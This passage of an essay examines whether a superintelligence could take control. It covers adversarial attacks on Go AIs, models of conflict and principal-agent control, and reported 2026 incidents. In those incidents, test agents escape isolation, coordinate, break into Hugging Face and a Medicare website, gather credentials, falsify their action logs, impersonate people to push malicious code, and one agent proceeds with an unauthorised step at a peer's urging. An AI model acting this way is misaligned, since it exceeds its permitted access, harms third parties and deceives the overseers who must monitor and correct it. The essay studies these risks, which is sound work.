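A piece is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman says that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. If people facing a superintelligence were like the eight-year-old, their armies and money might be worth much less to them than they expect, but if they were more like the international master, they could give up a good deal and still win.

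The rules of chess help the more intelligent side in some ways and hurt it in others. A human with an extra rook is not allowed to consult Stockfish, though doing so would make winning easy. People in a real conflict could ask other AI systems for help, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent system under human control might defeat a more intelligent one that wasn't. But chess players can also see the whole board and know that a game has begun. One of titotal's readers objected that a malevolent superintelligence would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people would not know there was a fight until it had made sure of winning.

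### Weak players that beat superhuman ones

Elo ratings place every player on one scale, so they can't describe a player who regularly beats a champion but loses to much weaker players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe such a player, a Go program they trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that no human could beat by ordinary play, yet it loses to human amateurs.

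In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. A human would see the danger, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. Searching longer helps only partly. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

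One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost guarantee a human professional a win against any opponent.

The attack took a lot of computing power, about 14% as much as KataGo's own training, and the researchers could test a copy of KataGo's network on any position they liked. A second AI found the weakness, which KataGo's many users had not found in the three years since its release.

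KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 47% of its games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **More training on ring positions.** A new adversary still won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move. Another beat a slightly older version 91% of the time with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more.
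- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a fresh adversary won 81% of games against it after training with less than 5% as much computing power.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The team built a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a design originally meant for images, and ring attacks beat it too.

These results are encouraging for anyone who might have to resist a superintelligence, since a much weaker player can beat a much stronger one by studying it. The people who own the computers an AI runs on could also test copies of it before any conflict began. But KataGo can't learn during a game or work out why it keeps losing to the same trick, and a more general system might do both. An AI could also use the method against people. They have blind spots too, which con artists exploit, and an AI could look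 for them by testing itself against good imitations of people.

### Two models of conflict

Odds games measure how far skill can make up for having less material, but only in particular games. Two simple mathematical models give rough estimates for conflicts in general.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the first during the First World War, in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Two forces of sizes A and B shoot at each other. Each soldier in the first force disables a enemies per minute, and each soldier in the second disables b. Then

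dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The first force wins if aA² is greater than bB². Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Under this rule, known as Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective to fight to a draw.

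Suppose 100 soldiers fight 1,000. If all are equally effective, the larger force wipes out the smaller and loses about five soldiers. If the 100 are each ten times as effective as their opponents, the larger force still wins, with about 949 soldiers left. Even if the 100 are each 99 times as effective, the larger force wins with 100 left.

A clever commander can do better with fewer soldiers by choosing how to fight. In a mountain pass where soldiers can only fight one against one, a force outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers ten times as good to match the enemy, rather than a hundred times as good. A commander can also fight the enemy one part at a time. A force of 1,000 would lose to 1,400 equally good soldiers if it met them all together. If it meets 700 of them first, it wins with about 714 left, and those survivors can beat the other 700 with about 141 left. This doesn't require better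 weapons, but it does require a plan and an enemy who fails to unite. To beat ten times its own number this way, a force would have to catch the enemy in more than a hundred separate groups.

The square law works against an AI with few machines. But if Karnofsky is right that there could be hundreds of millions of copies, and if they had weapons, the AIs might be the larger force.

Real battles don't follow the law closely. Lucas and Turkes (2004) fitted Lanchester's equations to daily records of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes and found that none of the basic versions fit particularly well. The equations leave out surprise, supplies, retreat, and soldiers who change sides, and the Spanish conquests depended heavily on people changing sides.

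The second model is the ratio contest, which economists use for lawsuits and lobbying as well as war. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, where effort is effectiveness (e) times resources (r):

p₁ = e₁r₁ / (e₁r₁ + e₂r₂)

Assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effective effort. A side that is ten times as effective but has a hundredth of the resources puts in a tenth of its opponent's effective effort, so it wins 0.1/1.1 of the time, or about 9%. In Lanchester's model, the same side would certainly lose.

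An underdog that can try again after losing has a much better chance of winning eventually. Ten independent attempts, each with a 9% chance of success, give about a 61% chance of at least one success. An AI that people shut down after its first failed attempt gets only one, but several AI systems in different companies might each get one.

In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that poor or weak groups often gain on richer ones because each side has to divide its resources between fighting and producing. The rich side has more to lose by neglecting production, while the poor side has little use for its resources except fighting.

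In a simple version of his model, two sides fight over everything they produce, and each gets a share in proportion to its fighting effort. One side has 100 units of resources, the other has 1, and they are equally good at fighting. The poor side puts its whole unit into fighting. The rich side does best by putting about 9 units into fighting and using the other 91 to produce. The poor side then has about a tenth of the total fighting effort and gets about 9 of those 91 units. If the poor side is instead ten times as effective at fighting, the rich side puts about 23 units into fighting, and the poor side gets about 30% of the remaining 77, or 23 units.

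So a clever side with few resources may do much better than 9%, because its opponent has other things to do. Governments may likewise treat AI security as one expense among many. But the rich side in this example accepts its losses because preventing them would take more resources than it loses. If it knew that it might lose everything for good, it would probably put far more into fighting. Hirshleifer also found that the paradox disappears when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small lead in effort brings a large lead in results. Squaring both efforts in the ratio contest to represent this lowers the underdog's chance of winning from 9% to 1%.

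Both models treat effectiveness as fixed, so the most important thing they leave out is invention. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army of about 25,000 faced about twice as many Mahdist soldiers. It killed more than 10,000 of them and lost about 50 men, because it had artillery and machine guns. Under the square law, its soldiers had to be only four times as effective to make up for being outnumbered, and the guns made them far more effective than that. If a superintelligence could invent weapons that far ahead of ours, even a hundredfold advantage would not be absurd.

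But the British had factories to make the guns, and an army to fire them. An AI that had only designed a superior weapon would still need somebody to build it, and testing it would give others a chance to notice. Inventions that spread or copy themselves, such as computer viruses, need much less manufacturing. They are therefore the most likely way for an agent with very few resources to do great damage, although doing damage would not necessarily give it control.

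### Chaos, experiments and missing data

Almost everything outside games, including inventing a weapon, takes more than thought. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much one more worker would add to a farm's harvest, given the land and tools it has. Amodei similarly asks how much a project would gain from more intelligence, and what else it needs. He lists other things that can hold a project back, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and people.

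In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose these errors double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then add only 20 days of useful forecasts, because the errors would return to their original size after about ten doublings. The real gain would be smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Thinking harder about the same measurements would presumably help even less. Still, existing forecasts left some room for improvement. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an AI system from 2023, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. It gave somewhat better forecasts for the next ten days, but it did not make good forecasts for the next season possible.

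An agent doesn't always need forecasts to do well. People can build roofs to keep out rain that they couldn't have predicted six months ahead. Even if politics is too chaotic to predict, a superintelligence might still do well by reacting to events faster than anyone else.

Some critics argue from the theory of computation that many planning problems are too hard for any intelligence. For example, to find the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every possibility, a computer would have to compare about 60 million billion routes. Turner (2022) replies in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that by this reasoning Hitler could never have threatened to conquer the world, because he would have had to solve such problems to supply an army in North America. Conquerors can succeed with supply lines that are good enough but not perfect.

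Turner's reply shows that hard problems don't make takeover impossible, but it suggests that more intelligence would not always help much. Ordinary software already finds routes within a few percent of the shortest, so a superintelligence could shorten them by only a few percent.

Slow experiments are a more serious obstacle. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and an AI does the thinking s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

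1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for thinking and eight for tests on cells, animals and patients. Instant thinking would cut this to eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast. Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. A tenfold gain requires thinking to take up at least 90% of the time, unless the AI can also shorten the experiments or run many of them at once. Amodei expects AI to do this by designing better experiments.

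A lack of data can stop even the best theorists. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where clever people have produced many theories but can't choose between them because the necessary measurements require enormous machines. A superintelligence might learn more from the existing data or design a cheaper machine, but someone would still have to build it.

Simulation already replaces some physical trials. Boeing says it tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Better software and computers removed most of the tests, though this took almost thirty years and did not remove them all. The political scientist Fukuyama therefore overstates the limits of simulation in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He claims that no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how material objects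 behave in the real world, so inventors will always have to build things, watch them fail and try again.

### The city without clean water

Fukuyama's best example is clean drinking water. An engineer at an AI company told an audience that artificial general intelligence would soon be able to bring it to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that engineers already know what a good water system looks like, and that the obstacles are people. Residents don't want to pay more for their water. Unionized workers fear losing their jobs to automation, and shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up the street. The finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices, and they will use violence against anyone who gets in their way.

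He concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but could not overcome them. Yet people sometimes have. Ek Sonn Chan took over the water authority of Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, in 1993, when it was losing about 72% of its water to leaks and theft. He installed meters, dismissed corrupt staff and cut off powerful customers who refused to pay. By 2008 the losses were about 6%. He evidently had a talent for this work that most managers of bad water systems lack, so a better implementation plan can make a large difference.

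He also had the legal right to fire people, the support of the prime minister, and money from foreign donors. A clever adviser with none of these could have written him an excellent plan but not carried it out. The engineer's AI would be in the adviser's position unless a city gave it the manager's powers.

Amodei's list of limits also includes laws and the need not to harm people, but he is writing about AI systems that would respect them. A system seeking control might ignore some of these limits. It could test a drug on people without permission, or pay the water gangs instead of fighting them. But unlike a law-abiding system, it would have to keep much of its work secret, and large projects are hard to hide.

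### How bottlenecks give way

Programming should be a favorable case for AI, since it needs no laboratory and little waiting for physical processes. But writing code is only part of releasing a program. Someone also has to decide what to build, test the program, and check any code an AI wrote.

Suppose coding takes up 40% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it three times as fast. Releases would come only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Even if coding took no time at all, they would come only about 1.7 times as fast. Users also might not download more programs, since having more to choose from doesn't give them more time to try new ones.

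An AI acting on its own might avoid some of these delays. A company that releases software has to satisfy customers and check that the code is safe, but an AI breaking into a computer system needs only a program that works once.

Amodei thinks many bottlenecks that are fixed in the short term will weaken over time, because intelligence can be used to remove them. For instance, researchers might learn to replace experiments on live animals with experiments in a dish, or help regulators design faster clinical trials.

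*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how long electric power took to raise factory productivity. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but factories made large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners mostly replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Someone who judged electricity by its effects in 1900 would have badly underestimated it, and anyone who judges AI by its effects today could make the same mistake.

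An AI might shorten a forty-year delay to a few years, and those years could help either people or the AI. If people notice the danger, they can use the time to improve their defences, with help from other AI systems. Otherwise, they may build the laboratories and automated factories that the AI lacks, because these are also useful for curing diseases and making cars.

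## Have AI systems turned ability into lasting control?

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to recruit helpers by persuasion, earn money and break into computers. In 2025 and 2026, much weaker AI systems did all three on a small scale. Their record shows how much control each ability has brought so far and how long that control lasted.

### Changing minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether AI systems can persuade people better than skilled humans can. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell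 participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

The researchers tried hard to make the human competition strong. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and ran a tournament among 1,154 people to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

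| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practicing against the AI and looking at what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the average AI.

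The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached ones. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

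Bostrom's term "social manipulation" suggests a mind that knows exactly what to say to each person. The AI in these experiments relied more on knowing its subject and writing very quickly. But the researchers had instructed it to persuade by giving information, so the results don't show what it could have done by other means. Even at human speed, it was as good as champion debaters who had trained against it.

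In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years got people to give about 7 pence more than the control group did. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 got them to give about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants about the policies again. The AI had initially moved this group's opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered the donors another chance to give about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

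Changing an opinion or winning a donation is also very different from commanding obedience. Dahl's threat to fail his student Jones raised by 98 percentage points the chance that Jones would read a book. Talking to the AI instead of a canvasser raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points, and they gave at most a pound, which they had just received. Participants could end the conversation at any time after the second exchange, and none had agreed to do whatever the AI asked next.

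The AI's lead over champion debaters makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion less plausible, at least for typed conversations about policy. But the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to charity is hardly against the giver's interests, so the result doesn't refute it. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys and were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI might do less well against someone the listener already knows and trusts.

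Small effects could still matter if an AI talked to millions of people. A two-point shift might decide a close referendum. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading. In the cases Hackenburg and colleagues consider most closely, though, the campaigns that used the AI or the companies that built it would gain the resulting power.

### Running a shop

AI systems have been less impressive at earning money. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic wanted to see how well an AI could run a simple business by itself (*Project Vend*, 2025).

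The AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual items employees requested. But it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic reports that at one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

Anthropic reported a second trial in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop made a profit with newer models and better tools, but still had a lot of trouble with legal problems and manipulative customers. Going from a loss to a profit within months is fast progress, but the shop was tiny, and its customers worked for Anthropic, which had built the AI that ran it.

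Even a brilliant AI shopkeeper would not have become rich, because a program cannot own property. The profit belonged to the companies behind the shop, which could have closed it at any time. Roman law had a similar arrangement, in which a slave could run a business with money that legally belonged to his master. Some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom, but they could do so only if the master agreed.

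Legal ownership would be less of an obstacle to an AI that broke the law. Whoever has the password to an account can usually spend the money in it until somebody notices, and an AI could also pay a person to own things on its behalf. Project Vend tested neither possibility. It shows that an AI can make a small profit when people give it a shop, stock and customers, which is much less than building a fortune that people can't take back.

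### Breaking into computers

AI systems have gone furthest in gaining unauthorized access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and the agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents contacted one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its internal messaging system and a limited amount of private data. By July 19 they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

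OpenAI invited three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, to investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

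The agents were trying to pass the test, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had found another way to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack gained them nothing. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

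Some of the agents' behavior nevertheless fits the third step of the takeover argument, that systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined contained such falsifications, all small.

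The incident also bears on Karnofsky's argument that AI systems could win by numbers, which critics doubt because the systems would have to act together. These agents began to act together within hours, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point worked on a job that originated with it. Another agent hesitated because its next step was unauthorized, but a message from a fellow agent was enough to make it go ahead. So the best example of an AI getting others to obey it comes from a group made up only of AIs. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

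But they did not all work together. Some got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Others read the message board and refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

As far as anyone has reported, the agents kept no access afterwards. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and the next day it connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible (the numbers that make up a trained model). When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, they had already been cancelled (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

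The three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also restricted them to events between June 26 and July 13, so most of what is known about the following week inside its own network comes from the company itself.

### The maintainer who refused

Later in July, an agent in a British government test tried to get a person to let it in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing the hacking abilities of seven models. AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them.

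In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, which anyone can use and propose changes to. The agent posed as several invented people to press one of the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

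AI systems have changed the minds of survey participants, but here an AI failed to win over one suspicious software maintainer. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differed. However, the maintainer had a project to protect and was used to checking other people's code, while the survey participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that the next maintainer would refuse too. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

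AISI's setup made the behavior more likely. It had opened internet access, removed the filters, and set up some tasks incorrectly, so they seemed impossible to solve within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. AISI does not yet know whether the agent, in its reasoning, treated its targets as real or as part of a fictional test.

### The Medicare files

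On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the site denied it access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

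Nobody noticed the breach until after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI found it while searching records of billions of past runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. OpenAI told the agency in charge four weeks later, on September 10, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

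The table compares how long it took people to discover what the agents were doing.

| What agents did | When it began | When people understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from inside OpenAI | May 26 | July 19–20 | About 8 weeks |
| Broke into the Medicare website | June 19 | By August 12 | Up to 8 weeks |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 16 (Hugging Face), July 20 (OpenAI) | Up to 5 days, 9 days |
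| Acted against real people in AISI's test | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |

Failure to notice what the agents were doing only partly explains the eight weeks in the first row. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They closed some of the routes the agents had used and accidentally wiped the message board. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new board.

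During testing in May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies. According to The Insider's Russian news report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, Google is at least the fourth large developer in 2026 to admit that one of its models had entered real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### What people did about it

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run and had moved staff to security and safety work. A few days after the Medicare breach became public in September, it postponed the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian news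 report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, did not appear (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, to require companies to report incidents within a fixed time, and to consider a new crime of failing to prevent an AI system from doing harm.

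HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computertrends' Czech report, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, says companies could still choose whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them.

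OpenAI could stop its agents, and a government could threaten OpenAI with penalties, but no agent could make either of them do anything. These responses were also slow and partly voluntary. Australia does not plan to introduce its legislation until 2027, and OpenAI chose to pause its training.

### Access without control

OpenAI and AISI could easily stop the agents that were still running, because they ran on the two organizations' own computers. But many had finished before anyone stepped in. The Medicare agent's run was long over when OpenAI found out about it, and Wijk and colleagues report that many of the runs involved in the attack on Hugging Face ended on July 12, a week before OpenAI's alert. Better safeguards would have helped. OpenAI later found that its model was over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT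 normally uses. The company also says that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident and improved its monitoring.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives a more alarming account. It reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't band together and escape from tests, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent this as the agents become more capable. The events of early July support this account, since closing the routes OpenAI knew about kept the agents off the internet for only a few days.

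The incidents are good evidence that AI systems can gain access without anybody's permission, but much weaker evidence that access leads to control over people. Human hackers have taken far more from Australia than OpenAI's agent did. In 2022 they obtained the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, the country's largest health insurer. They could use the data to blackmail the company, but Medibank refused to pay, and the hackers gained no lasting control over anyone.

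The agents didn't appear to be trying to govern anyone either. They were trying to get a better score on a test, or a figure for medical spending, so their failure to keep control is weak evidence of what they could have done if they had tried. They were also far less capable than a superintelligence would be. A system that was better at hiding, and had a reason to hide, might have gone unnoticed for much longer than eight weeks.

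The known cases may also be too reassuring. Histories of conquest favor the winners, but the record of AI break-ins tends to miss the most successful ones, because it includes only those that people discovered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a much more conspicuous attack had prompted it to look, and an agent that had kept its access unnoticed would not appear in the record. This is no reason to believe that such an agent exists, but the known cases can't rule one out.

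## Could people who hold power keep it from more capable AI systems?

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it owned the computers they ran on. People start with nearly all the world's money, weapons and positions of authority, so an AI system can gain power only by stealing it or being given it. People have reasons to give AI systems a lot of power, because a capable system is most useful when it can act without asking permission.

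Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. When a woman takes her car to a garage, she is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. He knows whether the brakes need replacing and she doesn't, so he can charge her for work the car doesn't need. But mechanics don't rule over car owners, and presidents who know no physics govern countries whose physicists build nuclear weapons.

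### How amateurs control experts

The car owner can refuse to pay until the brakes work. She can have an inspector check the repair, or get a quote from a second garage. She can also take her business elsewhere, though this threatens the mechanic only if he wants her as a repeat customer.

A simple model shows how audits and the threat of dismissal work together. An employee has a chance to steal an amount g. Her job is worth V more to her than her next best option. Her employer catches theft with probability q, and then takes the money back and fires her. If she steals, she ends up with V + g when she gets away with it and nothing when she doesn't, so honesty pays better if V > (1 − q)(V + g), which simplifies to

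q > g / (V + g)

If an employee could steal $10,000 and her job is worth an extra $90,000 to her, her employer has to catch more than one theft in ten to deter her. If the job is worth an extra $10,000, he has to catch more than half. Economists call this extra value an agency rent, a benefit the agent gets because the principal can't see everything she does. A cleverer employee might hide theft better, so that her employer would catch a smaller share of it. He would then have to pay her more, spend more on audits, or leave less money within her reach.

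The model is less encouraging when the agent has a lot to gain. If an agent could gain a thousand times what its position is worth to it, the principal has to catch about 99.9% of attempts. An AI system that could take over a country would be such an agent. It is also unclear what its position would be worth to a system that earns no salary, although it might want to keep running or to avoid retraining.

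Audits can fail to stop even people of ordinary ability. Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings, ran both its trading in Singapore and the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses in an account his bosses weren't watching. In 1994 the bank's own auditors recommended separating the two jobs, but Barings left him in charge of both. By February 1995 he had lost more than £800 million, and the bank collapsed.

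Several auditors are better than one if they make different mistakes. Three independent auditors who each catch half of all frauds together miss only one in eight. Three copies of the same AI system might all miss the same half. They might also cover for each other or for the agent they audit, since OpenAI's agents started cooperating even though the company had tried to keep them apart.

### The expert and the child king

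The sociologist Max Weber doubted that amateurs could control experts for long. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, because the officials know the files and keep much of what they know secret. He thought this held whether the master was a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. Weber wrote that when Otto von Bismarck left office in 1890 after decades in charge of Germany, Bismarck was surprised to see the officials he had regarded as his own creatures carry on as if nothing much had happened.

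But Weber also denied that being indispensable makes anyone powerful. If it did, he argued, slaves would have ruled wherever they did most of the work.

The economist Robin Hanson is much less worried about experts. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* answers Paul Christiano, who had described how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. Christiano expects people to train AI systems to pursue easily measured goals, because what people really want is hard to measure. An automated police force, for instance, might reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security. Some systems would also learn to seek influence, and eventually many might fail at once, with automated companies taking the money for themselves.

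Hanson replies that the huge economics literature on principals and agents doesn't support such fears. Agents are harder to control when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are a poor guide to effort, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. Economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the principal still tends to lose only a modest amount. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the benefits of using agents.

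Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable managers, and suspects the child would be better off.

Edward V became king of England in 1483, aged twelve. His uncle Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became his protector, arrested or executed several men who might have opposed him, and took the throne within three months. Edward disappeared. Henry VI had become king in 1422, before his first birthday, and kept his throne throughout his childhood. The leading lords had refused to give any of his uncles full control. Nothing suggests that Henry's guardians were less able than Edward's, but they were better placed to stop each other.

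These cases support Hanson's view that an agent's ability is not the main problem. But he assumes that other things are equal, which is harder to accept for AI. A much smarter agent would probably be better at hiding what it does, harder to replace and better at coordinating with other agents. Hanson lists all three among the things that make agents hard to control.

### What the economic models leave out

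The models also omit much of what worries Christiano and Bostrom. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chooses. In the theft example, the employer knows that his employee might steal, and the employee can't do anything the employer has never imagined. Very few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, because economists more often study the reverse, such as a customer who misunderstands a contract that a large company wrote.

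Economists would learn little by adding an unexpected action to their models. If they assume that the agent has a harmful option the principal doesn't know about, and that the agent would benefit from taking it, the model will predict that the agent takes it. The uncertainty is whether AI systems will have such options, and no model of incentives can resolve that.

Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that human contracts usually fail to cover every situation, even where there are courts. If a contract for a crop of peas doesn't mention rotten peas, a judge can decide what the farmer and the buyer would have wanted, and the farmer has to obey because the state is stronger than he is. Hanson's critics doubt that courts would be stronger than a superintelligence. The assumption that courts can enforce contracts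 seems reasonable for systems about as capable as people, particularly if other AI systems help enforce the rules.

Finally, agency rents don't include what an agent later does with its gains or its position. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot and killed her in 1984, when she was prime minister of India. Measuring how much they were overpaid would have revealed nothing about the danger. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents, which add up until the systems have more influence over the future than people do. He has said he doesn't expect their rents to be unusually large.

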